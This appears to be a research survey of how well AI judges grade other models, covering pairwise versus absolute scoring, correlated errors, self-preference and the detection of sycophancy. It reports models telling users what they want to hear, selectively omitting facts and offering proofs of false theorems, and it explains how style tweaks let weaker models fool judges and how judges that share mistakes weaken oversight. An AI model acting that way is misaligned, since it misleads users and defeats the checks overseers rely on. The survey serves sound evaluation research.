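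When five judges scored each response alone from 1 to 5, the good one got the higher score in 63.0% of pairs. When they saw both responses together, they chose the good one 89.0% of the time. In the separate scoring, 35.9% of pairs tied, and the flawed response scored higher in only about 1%. Counting each tie as half gives an AUC of about 0.81, so the fair comparison is 81% with 89%. Most of pairwise grading's apparent advantage comes from ties on the coarse five-point scale, and the remaining eight points may come from seeing the two responses side by side.

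A study with human judges supports the same conclusion. Yang and colleagues recruited 51 lawyers, with a median of 10 years' experience, to assess work on 30 tasks such as drafting clauses and analysing court filings. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the work at three intended levels of quality: excellent, good and intermediate. For each task, a lawyer either scored three pieces of work with an expert-written rubric or compared them in pairs.

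The lawyers preferred the piece of higher intended quality in 66.9% of comparisons, while rubric scores put it ahead 54.2% of the time, with ties counting half. The median time was 1.92 minutes for a comparison and 4.73 minutes for a rubric score. After pooling all the lawyers' judgments on a task, the average rank correlation with the intended order was 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubrics. This gap looks much larger than the gap for single judgments because pooling removes much of the random error, and because a ranking of three items can change a lot when two swap places. Eight LLM judges also did better with comparisons than with rubrics.

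Length accounts for much of this advantage. The better work was usually longer, so the researchers had some lawyers judge 300 further pairs in which they had reversed which piece was longer. They estimate that about 66% of the lawyers' above-chance preference for better work is associated with length. Favoring longer work may be reasonable, since a thorough legal analysis may need more space, but a lawyer who just chose the longer document would also have scored well.

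The rubrics and comparisons also differed in more than format. The rubrics listed specific criteria, while the comparisons asked for an overall preference, so the result may reflect how well these rubrics fitted the intended quality levels. On about three-quarters of criterion-level comparisons, the better and worse work got the same number of points. For the LLM judge GPT-5.4, deductions for faults such as irrelevant material cancelled out the extra points that better work earned, and removing the deductions made its rubric scores much more accurate. The researchers had also used GPT-5.4's comparisons to check that the quality levels were distinguishable, which may have favoured comparison.

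### Comparing solutions that are all correct

Benchmark scores stop being informative once all the leading models solve nearly every question. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests whether a judge can still tell the models apart by how they reach the correct answer. The researchers selected questions that the three best models of one half-year had all solved. They showed judges only correct solutions to these questions, from 16 models released in the following half-years, and tried to predict each model's capability on harder questions. Each judge was one of the three older models, so it was often weaker than the models it judged.

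In pairwise grading, the judge said which of two solutions came from the more capable model. In absolute grading, it rated a model's capability from 1 to 10 based on one solution. The study measures capability on a scale where GPT-4o (May 2024) scores −0.16 in science and GLM-5.2 (early 2026) scores 1.68. The mean squared error was 0.26 for pairwise grading and 1.01 for absolute grading. Always predicting the older models' average gave an error of 1.37.

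Pairwise and absolute grading gave different results on a physics question that asks for the two possible energies of a simple quantum system. The small model gpt-oss-20b recalled the relevant fact and answered in a few lines, while GLM-5.2 derived it. The judge gave both solutions 6 out of 10 when it saw them separately, but preferred GLM-5.2's in both orders when it saw them together. The judge correctly identified the stronger model, but it missed a mistake in the derivation, which says that the squares of 1 and −1 add up to 1, when they add up to 2. It apparently rewarded the presence of a derivation without checking it properly.

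Pairwise grading was much more accurate than absolute grading in coding (an error of 0.14 compared with 1.41) and cybersecurity (0.26 compared with 1.48). In science and mathematics, its advantage was smaller and changed over time, with absolute grading more accurate for models from early 2026. For these models, pairwise grading in mathematics did worse than predicting the average, and its error grew as the researchers added more questions, evidently because the extra comparisons reinforced a systematic mistake.

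The study's results are encouraging for the use of judges weaker than the model they grade, because the error of pairwise grading did not increase as the new models moved further ahead of the best older one, while the errors of all the other methods did. But the method can fail on a new kind of model. Judges from late 2024 greatly underestimated the mathematical ability of the first reasoning models, which appeared in early 2025. The squared error was 6.20 for the five reasoning models and 0.24 for three ordinary models from the same period. Hiding the reasoning text from the judge reduced the error for the reasoning models only to 3.37. The signs that had distinguished strong models from weak ones no longer did so, and absolute grading also failed badly in that period, so the problem was not specific to pairwise comparison.

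### Style and close calls

Pairwise grading magnifies small differences between answers, including ones that don't matter. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* with four open judges from 2024. They took pairs of answers from MT-Bench, noted which one each judge preferred, and had another model make the losing answer more assertive, wordy or flattering without changing its content. The judges switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of cases in pairwise grading and 9% in absolute grading.

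MT-Bench has no objective answer key for most questions, so some of the original preferences may have been wrong, and a switch isn't always an error. A second test avoided this problem by using a program to check whether answers followed three formatting instructions, such as using exactly three paragraphs. In both formats, judges generally favoured the answer that followed every instruction. But when the researchers made the worse answer more assertive, pairwise accuracy fell sharply if that answer broke only one or two instructions, while absolute accuracy barely changed.

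The judges also rarely declared ties in pairwise grading, although the prompt allowed them. When both answers followed all the instructions and differed only in tone, the judges declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of cases, while absolute scores were identical in 85% to 93%.

These results seem to conflict with Remeli and Hardt's finding that style hardly affected their rankings. The results probably differ because Remeli and Hardt used answers as the models wrote them, while Tripathi and colleagues deliberately improved the style of worse answers. Poor style and poor content often go together in unedited answers, but a developer who wants a higher ranking can improve the style without improving the content. When Tripathi and colleagues made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive, those models rose considerably in the pairwise ranking and less in the absolute one. Remeli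 and Hardt did not test models optimised to win comparisons.

Comparisons are also unstable when two answers are nearly equal. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI judges compare the same pair of answers 50 times, in random order, for each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the most common verdict on the same pair. On the least stable task, 56% did, which was possible because the judges could also declare a tie. When the judges scored the answers separately, the average gap between their scores was only 0.19 points out of 10 for one judge and 0.36 for the other. It took 11 repeats for the most common verdict to have a 95% chance of matching the one from all 50.

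The study was small and deliberately used close pairs, and nobody determined which answers were better. If two answers are equally good, an unstable verdict reflects that more accurately than a stable preference would. Running each comparison only once and treating the winner as better is risky.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang et al., 2025) measured on a larger scale how judges handle answers of similar quality. Thirteen judges compared six answers to each of 650 questions, seeing every pair in both orders. Six models of very different ability wrote the answers in the easy version, while Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six in the hard version. From the easy version to the hard one, the share of pairs with inconsistent verdicts rose from 7% to 25% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most consistent judge, and from 14% to 44% for GPT-5-Chat.

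When two verdicts on the same pair contradict each other, at least one must be wrong, so at least 12% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts and 21% of GPT-5-Chat's on the hard version were errors. The true figures could be much higher, because a judge can give the same wrong verdict both times, for example if it always prefers the longer answer. People found the hard version difficult too. When two graduate students saw the same pair in opposite orders, they disagreed in 33% of cases, compared with 15% on the easy version.

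The researchers suggest that judges change their criteria depending on which two answers they see. To test this, they had each judge write one rubric per question and use it for every comparison, which reduced inconsistency by 16.1%. GPT-5-Chat's absolute scores agreed with its pairwise verdicts on 78% of easy pairs but only 42% of hard ones. The study doesn't establish which format was right when they disagreed.

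### Choosing a format for the purpose

For ranking models, pairwise comparison is most useful when the judge is weak for the task or gives almost every answer the same score. If the judge can solve most of the questions, absolute grading is usually as good and needs fewer verdicts. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models, but Remeli and Hardt got accurate rankings on two benchmarks from 20% to 30% of the pairs. With either format, a public leaderboard needs some protection against models that have learned to exploit the judge's preferences.

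Ranking answers to the same question by pairwise comparison, such as several drafts from one model, can reveal differences that a coarse score hides. The judge should see each pair in both orders and be allowed to call a tie, and it needs to compare close pairs several times. Absolute scores on a finer scale, averaged over several gradings, might give much of the same benefit, because they also remove ties and random shifts in leniency. Absolute scores are probably safer if the answers may differ in tone for reasons unrelated to quality.

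Deciding whether an answer is correct, or whether a model is safe enough to release, requires an absolute standard. Pairwise comparisons don't provide one, because the better of two answers can still be wrong. A Bradley–Terry ranking doesn't provide one either, because adding the same number to every model's strength leaves all the predicted results unchanged. The ranking can therefore be the same whether every model is excellent or every model fails.

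In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the judges chose the better of two responses 89.0% of the time but were much less reliable when deciding whether a single response was acceptable. Kimi K2.5 found the most errors, recognising 66.5% of them, but it objected to 24.6% of the good responses. Qwen3-32B objected to 2.5% of the good responses but recognised 32.0% of the errors. The pairwise figure is weak evidence of how well these judges would monitor a real assistant, because they would have no matched response to compare with each of its responses.

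Pairwise comparisons can contribute to an absolute judgment if the developer already knows how good some of the competitors are. The saturation study estimated capability this way. It first used comparisons among older models, whose capability was known, to measure how strongly a difference in capability affects the judge's verdicts. Suppose each extra unit of capability adds 2 to the logarithm of the odds of winning. A new model that beats an older one of capability 1.0 in 88% of comparisons has log odds of about 2, so its estimated capability is 2.0. A developer could set a pass mark similarly, by comparing new answers with one that experts consider barely acceptable. But the estimate is accurate only if the measured relationship between capability and winning also holds for the new model. It did not hold for the first reasoning models, and the predictions in mathematics were 2.1 to 3.0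 units too low.

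## Evidence on mistakes that judges and judged models share

A more capable judge makes fewer mistakes, but its judgments improve little if the judged model shares more of its remaining mistakes. In the solver model, a judge that solves 65% of the questions with a shared-error rate of 0.35 has the same AUC, 0.65, as a judge that solves 50% with a shared-error rate of 0.2.

### Measuring the overlap

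Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are usually right. A measure called error consistency corrects for this. Two unrelated models that each solve 90% of the questions will both be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%, so they match on 82%. If they actually match on 91%, which is halfway from 82% to 100%, their error consistency is 0.5.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, point out two flaws in this measure. It treats two different wrong answers as agreement, and it ignores how confident each model was. They propose chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA) instead:

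CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that two models choose the same option when each samples from the probabilities it gives the options. Chance agreement is that probability for two unrelated models that give the correct option the same average probability as the real models and split the rest evenly among the wrong options. For two models that give the correct option an average probability of 60% on ten-option questions, chance agreement is 0.6² + 0.4²/9 = 0.38. If their observed agreement is 0.6, their CAPA is 0.36.

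But CAPA also counts shared correct answers, so these two models could reach 0.36 by solving exactly the same questions, even if they never gave the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% for random wrong answers. Among 349 models on another, it was 42%, compared with 13%. One pair from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time.

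### The effect on judges' scores

Goel and colleagues tested whether a judge's similarity to a model affects how it marks that model's answers. They had 39 models answer 8,707 difficult questions twice, once as multiple choice and once in free text. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each of nine judges. The judges then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key.

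Judges passed more answers from models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and the share passed. Some of this correlation reflects accuracy, because the models most similar to a capable judge are usually capable too. Correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B passed 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model had answered more of the multiple-choice questions correctly (51% compared with 41%).

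Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias, after the tendency of recruiters to prefer candidates like themselves. But the pattern can arise without any such preference. In the solver model, the share of answers that a judge passes equals how often it agrees with the judged model. Multiple-choice accuracy is also an imperfect control for the quality of free-text answers.

Kim and colleagues calculated how shared mistakes affect a leaderboard by having one model act as the judge, with its multiple-choice answers as the answer key for all the others. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones.

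Suppose a judge solves 80 of 100 questions and passes answers that match its own. A weaker model solves 50, of which the judge gets 45 right. Both are wrong on 15 questions, and if they give the same wrong answer on 60% of these, the judge passes 9 wrong answers along with the 45 correct ones, for a score of 54%. A stronger model solves 90, of which the judge gets 78 right. Both are wrong on 8, and at the same 60% rate the stronger model scores about 83%. The gap between the models shrinks from 40 points to 29 because the weaker model gets credit for mistakes it shares with the judge and the stronger one loses credit on questions the judge cannot solve.

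### Whether errors converge as models improve

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models were more similar to each other, especially if they were instruction-tuned, and question difficulty explained little of this trend. Kim and colleagues found the same trend in shared wrong answers. Models shared more mistakes if they had the same developer, the same architecture or a similar size, but more accurate models still shared more after the researchers controlled for these factors.

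Faulty answer keys may account for part of the convergence. As models improve, questions with a wrong key make up a growing share of their apparent errors, and two good models would both answer those questions correctly and be marked wrong. Even so, these results suggest that a developer can't assume a strong model from another company will be an independent judge.

Differences between models also seem to help in training. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller ones and found that the larger model improved more on tasks where the two were less similar. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, which weakened to −0.35 after they controlled for the gap in accuracy.

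### Justified and unjustified self-preference

A judge shares more mistakes with itself than with any other model. Several studies had found that judges prefer their own answers, which could be bias or could be because a strong model's answers are often better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) separated these explanations using mathematics, factual and coding questions with known answers. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models, seeing each pair in both orders.

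The researchers calculated two figures for pairs with exactly one correct answer. The legitimate self-preference ratio is the share of a judge's votes for its own answer in which that answer was correct. The harmful self-preference propensity is how often the judge voted for its own answer when only the other one was correct. The table gives both for one family of judges.

| Judge | Legitimate, maths | Harmful, maths | Legitimate, facts | Harmful, facts |
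|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 84% | 58% | 41% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94% | 57% | 69% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 95% | 60% | 77% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 98% | 71% | 80% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 97% | 86% | 84% | 74% |

The legitimate ratio (how often a judge is right when it votes for its own answer) and the harmful propensity (how often it votes for its own answer when that answer is wrong) both generally rise with capability. In mathematics, the largest model was nearly always right when it voted for itself, but it also usually voted for itself when it was wrong. Both figures can be high because the legitimate ratio depends heavily on how often the judge's answer is the correct one. If that is true of 95 pairs out of 100, a judge that always votes for itself has a legitimate ratio of 95% and a harmful propensity of 100%. A high legitimate ratio is therefore weak evidence that a judge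 can find its own mistakes.

Judges' harmful propensity fell when they reasoned before giving a verdict. In mathematics, it fell from 71% to 56% for Qwen2.5-32B with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, and was 35% for a version trained to reason at length. The reductions were smaller on factual questions.

However, a judge that votes for its own wrong answer may be unable to answer the question, and might have voted for anyone's wrong answer. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average vote probability of 54%, 20 points more than it gave the replacements, though on only 20 examples. For most smaller judges, the difference in mathematics was close to zero or negative. Across 37,448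 comparisons, including subjective tasks, this kind of general uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference. With this control, step-by-step reasoning no longer helped consistently.

The control shows why a judge errs but does not make its verdicts more accurate. A vote for a wrong answer is still wrong even if the judge would have made the same mistake about another model's answer. If Roytburg and colleagues are right, barring models from judging their own answers would prevent only a small share of these errors.

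Hiding who wrote an answer doesn't solve the problem either. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2026) had five judges compare answers to questions about long texts. DeepSeek-V3 preferred its own answers 73% of the time, although they were better only 66% of the time. Replacing two words in a judge's answer with synonyms reduced its preference for its own wrong answers. But when the judge rewrote the other model's answer in its own style, that preference grew stronger. Mahbub and Feng conclude that when the answers don't differ in style, the judge chooses the one it agrees with.

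### Judges from other model families

A judge from a different model family might share fewer mistakes with the judged model. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* with 37 models and nine sets of questions. They measured a judge's usefulness as the accuracy of the answers it accepts minus the accuracy of all the judged model's answers. Suppose a model answers 60% of the questions correctly. If a judge accepts 90% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones, 82% of the accepted answers are correct, a gain of 22 percentage points. If the judge instead accepts 60% of the wrong answers, the gain is only 9 points.

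Judges gained least when checking their own answers and most when checking answers from other model families. Models that were better at solving problems accepted more wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but slightly fewer from other families. Among pairs of models from different families, judges accepted more wrong answers when the two models worded their solutions more similarly.

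Part of this difference may come from the judged model's strength. When a strong model checks itself, it is grading a strong model, which has less room for improvement and makes errors that are harder to find. The other families it checks include many weaker models. *Verification Mirage* (2026) handles this problem better, using medical questions about images. Even after adjusting for each judge's leniency and for how readily judges accept each model's errors, every judge was more likely to accept its own errors than those of other models.

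A judge's own errors are not always the hardest for it to find. In the experiment by Pandit and colleagues, GPT-5 had more trouble with Gemini's proofs than with its own. Model family is only a rough guide to whether a judge shares the judged model's mistakes, and a developer who has some questions with known answers can measure how much their mistakes overlap.

### Order effects and repeated votes

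A developer can also ask the same judge several times and take the majority verdict. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) uses LLMBar, a set of 419 answer pairs designed to mislead judges, to test this method and the effect of answer order.

The small model Qwen3-1.7B changed its verdict on 32.0% of pairs when the two answers swapped places. Four successive releases of the stronger MiniMax models did so on 11.7% to 14.7% of pairs, and the newest release had the highest rate of the four. Across all eight judges, accuracy and sensitivity to order correlated at −0.96. More accurate judges are thus less sensitive to order, but evaluators still need to show them each pair in both orders.

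Extra votes barely improved accuracy. Qwen3-1.7B was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. This judge is a poor test of voting, because its accuracy is below the 50% expected from guessing and five fully independent votes would have lowered it to about 43%. Voting also did little for the stronger judges, which are a better test.

Taking a majority vote over repeated judgments from one judge removes occasional slips, but not mistakes that the judge makes consistently. Suppose a judge is right 95% of the time on 70 questions and 10% of the time on 30 others, which gives an average accuracy of 69.5%. If each vote had an independent 69.5% chance of being right on every question, a majority of five would be right 83% of the time. But a majority of five from this judge is right almost every time on the 70 questions and almost never on the 30, so its accuracy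 is only 70.2%.

The correlation between two votes in this example is about 0.72. Yang and colleagues estimated 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax judges and 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 judges. Their predictions of a jury's accuracy were typically within one percentage point of the true figure when they accounted for these correlations, but off by 8 to 9 points when they assumed independent votes.

### When mixed juries help

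Juries of different models have the same problem to a lesser degree. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, describes it with a formula from survey statistics. If k judges have an average correlation φ between their errors, they are worth

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. Kohli's nine judges came from seven model families and had an average correlation of 0.39 on the main task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. That makes them worth 2.2 votes, and no number of further judges with the same correlation could raise this above 2.6. Pairs from different families had an average correlation of 0.39, barely less than the 0.44 for pairs from the same family. The highest correlation of all, 0.60, was between a Claude model and a Gemini model.

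The table compares the majority verdict with the best single judge, and with a simulation in which the same judges make independent errors.

| Task | Majority of nine | Best single judge | With independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Choosing the better response | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

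Even when all nine judges agreed on an MNLI item, their verdict was wrong 9.1% of the time. Some of these errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, because the answer key for the first three tasks is the majority view of 100 people. But the last task has fixed labels, and the judges' errors were at least as correlated on it. Weighting the judges by accuracy, or estimating their error rates statistically, closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual majority and the simulation.

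A mixed jury can still be useful when nobody knows which judge is best. On MNLI, the judges averaged 67.5% accuracy, and the majority vote was 4.5 points more accurate than a judge picked at random would be on average. Kohli needed the correct answers to identify the best judge.

Juries also do better when their members are about equally accurate. Three judges that are each right 80% of the time reach 90% by majority vote if their errors are independent. Under the same assumption, one judge at 84% and two at 70% reach only 84.3%, so even a small correlation between their errors would make this jury less accurate than its best member.

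Other judges can correct the best judge's mistakes only if they don't share them, and a different design does not guarantee this. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three recent LLM judges with the decision model Jev. The judges rated essays, dialogues and other texts on scales that people had also used. On Jev's 84 most confident errors, the LLM judges gave the same wrong rating 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. With more expensive models from the same three companies, the figure was still 94.8%.

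Many of these errors concern texts on which the human raters disagreed, so the judges' verdicts may sometimes have been reasonable. But the overlap in errors limited how much a second judge could improve accuracy. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated a system in which Jev passes its least confident verdicts to one of the LLM judges. This system often cut costs, but it was at most 2.7 points more accurate than the best single judge, even when they used the correct ratings to choose the confidence threshold. No jury they tested was significantly more accurate than its best member.

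## Experiments on detecting sycophancy and subtle dishonesty

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear, against the evidence or against what the model would otherwise say. A sycophantic model gets a fact wrong for users who already believe the wrong answer, whereas a model that doesn't know the fact gets it wrong for everyone. A judge that knows the right answer can grade correctness, but to detect sycophancy or other dishonesty, it may also have to work out why the model answered as it did.

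### What the judge has to know

Suppose a user plans to put all their savings into one company's shares, and a model replies that the plan is sound. To call this reply sycophantic, a judge must determine whether the plan is sound. It must also determine how the model would have answered someone with no stake in the plan, because a model that gives everyone the same bad advice is mistaken rather than sycophantic. Finally, it must take into account what the user told the model, since the reply might be reasonable if the user mentioned also having a large pension.

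An answer can contain most of the evidence of sycophancy or subtle dishonesty, or almost none of it. The cases below are ordered from the most visible evidence to the least.

| Case | Example | What the judge needs besides the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Open flattery | "What a brave and brilliant plan!" | Some idea of whether the plan deserves praise |
| Unexplained reversal | "You're right, it isn't risky after all" | The earlier conversation |
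| Plausible falsehood | A neat argument, with a hidden mistake, that one company's shares are safer than a mix of many | The truth, or enough skill to find the mistake |
| Selective accuracy | Three true reasons to expect the company to grow, and nothing about its debts | The missing facts, and what the model tells a neutral user |

A more capable judge should be better at catching the plausible falsehood, because that answer contains an error. Every sentence in the selective answer is true, so checking the sentences one by one finds nothing wrong. Even a judge that knows about the debts can't tell from the answer whether the model left them out to please the user, to keep the answer short, or because it didn't know about them.

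### Judges that see only the response

*Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (Jiang, Li et al., 2026) tested whether a detector can recognise sycophancy from a single response. The researchers wrote 600 everyday topics, such as cleaning up after pets, and asked each of 17 models 30 times whether each one was good or bad. They kept a topic for a model if at least 80% of that model's answers agreed. Then, in a new conversation, a user stated the opposite preference without giving a reason and asked the same question, again 30 times. The researchers labelled an answer sycophantic if it switched to the user's side. This gave 290,460 labelled responses. The share that switched ranged from 5% for Gemini 3 Flash to 56% for Mistral-7B, and was generally lower for more capable models.

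The detectors saw only the response, not the question, the user's preference or the model's usual answer. The researchers had also told the models not to mention the user's preference at the start of the reply, so there was little open flattery to notice. Many of these responses probably resemble the selective answer about the shares, since they make a reasonable case for one side of a two-sided question.

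Two LLM judges did little better than chance. Averaged over five families of judged models, Qwen2.5-7B had an AUC of 0.59 and Llama-3.1-8B had 0.54. The best detector was RoBERTa-large, a much smaller language model that the researchers trained on labelled responses, with an average AUC of 0.70. Guessing would give 50% accuracy, and Qwen2.5-7B reached 55%, Llama-3.1-8B 52% and RoBERTa-large 65%.

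The classifier's success shows that the responses contain some evidence of sycophancy, but part of that evidence seems to be the style of particular models. RoBERTa-large had an AUC of 0.88 on Mistral models and 0.60 on Gemini models. A smaller version averaged 0.67 on the model family it was trained on and 0.60 on other families. On responses from GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the newest models in the test, all the detectors performed close to chance.

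These results provide little evidence about the effect of judge capability, because both judges are small by 2026 standards and both lacked context that would have made the task easier. A frontier model might do much better, or the missing context might keep it near chance too. A capable judge could try answering the neutral question itself. If most models call cleaning up after pets good, a response that calls it bad is probably a reversal. The solver model applies here too, but the judge's competence is now how often its own neutral answer matches the judged model's. The method would fail on topics where models normally disagree.

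The procedure can also mislabel chance variation as sycophancy. Suppose a model calls something good in 80% of its neutral answers, and still does so in 80% after the user objects. The user's preference has had no effect, but the procedure labels 20% of the answers sycophantic, and no detector could tell these from ordinary variation. Such chance reversals must have been rare for Gemini 3 Flash, whose overall sycophancy rate was only 5%, but they may have been more common for other models.

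A more basic objection is that a preference can be a good reason to change advice. Jiang and colleagues argue that a reversal can only be sycophancy, because the topics have no correct answer and the user adds no relevant information. But whether a course of study is a good choice depends partly on whether the student wants to take it. Models reversed most often on education (39%) and on relationships and the workplace (32% each), and least often on the environment (7%). Some of the reversals on personal topics may be good advice.

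### Judges that see the truth or the user's beliefs

When a model is asked to prove a false theorem, the correct response is not in dispute. For *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026) took problems from 2025 mathematics competitions and had GPT-5-mini turn each into a plausible but false statement. For example, one original problem asks for a proof that a certain polynomial has a non-real root, and the false version asks for a proof that all its roots are real. A former International Mathematical Olympiad medallist checked the results, leaving 501 problems. Petrov et al. then asked eleven models to prove the false statements. GPT-5 offered a proof in 28.5% of cases and DeepSeek-V3.1 in 70.1%.

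The judge saw the original theorem, the false version and the response. It sorted responses into four groups, depending on whether the model tried to prove the false statement, noticed that it was false, restored the original theorem, or both disproved the false statement and restored the original. On 240 responses, the majority of five GPT-5-mini verdicts matched the researchers' hand labels 95% of the time, and 98% of the time on the simpler question of whether the response was sycophantic.

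This is a far easier task than checking a competition proof. Comparing the two versions is usually enough to identify that one is false, so the judge only has to check whether the response defends the false statement, without finding the flaw in the argument. The small model Qwen3-4B solved just 34% of the original problems and fell for 56% of the false ones, but as a judge it matched the human labels 92% of the time. The original theorem served as an answer key, which made up for Qwen3-4B being weak at the underlying mathematics and weaker than most of the models it would have to judge.

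Without the original theorem, the same model was much less useful. Petrov and colleagues had Qwen3-4B write four responses to each false statement and pick the best in a knockout tournament. This reduced the share of sycophantic answers from 55.5% to about 50%. Picking a non-sycophantic answer whenever there was one would have reduced it to about 43%, so the model achieved less than half of the possible improvement. The two settings aren't exactly comparable, because here the model was judging its own answers and would tend to repeat its mistakes.

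A response that "proves" a false theorem may also be an honest mistake. GPT-5 tried to prove the false version of a problem 47% of the time when it couldn't solve the original, and 21% of the time when it could. The latter cases are better evidence of sycophancy, since GPT-5 had shown that it could prove the true statement. The researchers also asked Qwen3-4B to disprove the false statements, and it tried 98% of the time. They take this as evidence that the model's answers follow the user's belief, but a model that attempts whatever it is asked to do, without knowing which statement is true, would behave in the same way. The judge's 98% accuracy therefore measures how well it recognises support for a false statement, whatever the model's reason for giving it.

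*PersistBench* gives the judge the user's beliefs instead of the truth. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied chatbots that keep notes about a user from earlier conversations. In 200 of their test cases, the notes record a belief or trait of the user, who then asks a question that calls for a neutral answer. For example, a user whose notes record a belief that remote workers are lazy might ask how a manager should assess a team that works from home. The judge, Kimi-K2-Thinking, sees the notes, the question and the response, and rates how much the notes distorted the response on a scale from 1 to 5. A score of 3 or more counts as sycophantic.

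On 50 responses that a person had also scored, the judge agreed with the person 78% of the time. Its reported precision of 83% and recall of 81% imply that it correctly classified 25 of the 31 sycophantic responses and 14 of the 19 acceptable ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.77. Labeling every response sycophantic would have matched the person's verdicts 62% of the time. People also found the task hard, and on another 40 cases the judge agreed with the human scores at least as well as the human scorers agreed with one another.

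An error rate like this matters more when a test repeats the judgment. Pulipaka and colleagues sample three responses per case and count a failure if the judge flags any of them. If the judge wrongly flags 5 in 19 acceptable responses, and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one of three acceptable responses 60% of the time. The best model in the benchmark, GPT-5.2, had a failure rate of 59%. Nineteen responses are too few for a precise estimate, and errors on three similar responses are probably correlated, which would reduce the effect. Still, the absolute failure rates are less reliable than the ranking of the models. That ranking closely followed human preferences in a separate check with eight models and six raters.

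This kind of judge also can't tell sycophancy from coincidental agreement, because it knows the user's belief but not the model's usual answer. In a control experiment, the researchers ran five models without giving them the notes, but still showed the notes to the judge. It marked about 30% of the cases as failures, although the models couldn't have been adapting to beliefs they had never seen. Some of these responses may have been too agreeable in general, but others probably happened to agree with the user.

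### Paired tests

A paired test supplies the missing information by asking the model the same question with and without the user's opinion. If a is the user's answer, the effect of the opinion is

effect = P(model answers a | user states a) − P(model answers a | neutral question)

A judge can measure this without knowing whether a is true, because it only has to read which answer the model gave each time. If the answers are multiple-choice options, a program can do that. Jiang and colleagues made their labels this way. GPT-4.1-mini read the stance of each response, mostly from a "good" or "bad" line at the top, and the researchers compared it with the model's usual stance. Knowing the usual stance made it easy to label responses that their two judges could barely classify without it.

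Paired answers can also help a judge detect selective accuracy. If the model tells neutral users about the company's debts but doesn't tell the enthusiastic one, the judge can spot the omission by comparing the answers, without knowing about the debts beforehand. Since what a model includes varies between answers, a developer would need several answers of each kind to establish that the omission depends on the user.

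Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) used a paired test in *Talked Out of the Truth*, a study of models that reason about images. They asked five models 462 questions about clock faces, pathology slides, mathematical figures and photographs of people. They then repeated the questions each model had answered correctly, this time with a user asserting a wrong answer. GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the results, and Gemini 3 Flash broke ties. The judges saw the correct answer, the user's claim, and the model's reasoning and answer with and without the pressure.

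The panel judged whether the model had given in to the user, both in its final answer and in its reasoning. Its verdicts matched the majority of three human annotators on 97.5% of 200 responses for the final answer and 97.0% for the reasoning. The annotators agreed with one another 93% to 96% of the time.

The second figure is weak evidence that judges can detect hidden sycophancy in a model's reasoning, because the test contained very little of it. The panel labelled the reasoning and the answer as both sycophantic or both not in at least 95% of responses from every model. A judge that ignored the reasoning and copied its verdict on the answer would have done almost as well. In a sample of 200, only a handful of responses can have had sycophantic reasoning and an honest answer, or the reverse.

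The judges did much worse at identifying where sycophantic reasoning first went wrong. When the panel and the annotators agreed that the reasoning was sycophantic, they also had to choose where the first error occurred: in reading the image, in the derivation, in expressing doubt, in deferring to the user, or in stating the answer. The panel matched the human majority in 65% of these cases. The annotators matched one another in only 55% to 62%, so the categories may be too vague for anyone to apply consistently.

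A paired test makes the judge's task easier but needs careful design. On the yes-or-no pathology questions, the user always asserted the opposite of the correct answer, so any change from a correct answer matched the user. A model that guessed at random would get half the questions right at first, then change half of those answers when asked again, and so appear 50% sycophantic. To rule this out, an experiment has to ask the neutral question more than once and subtract the changes that occur without the user's assertion.

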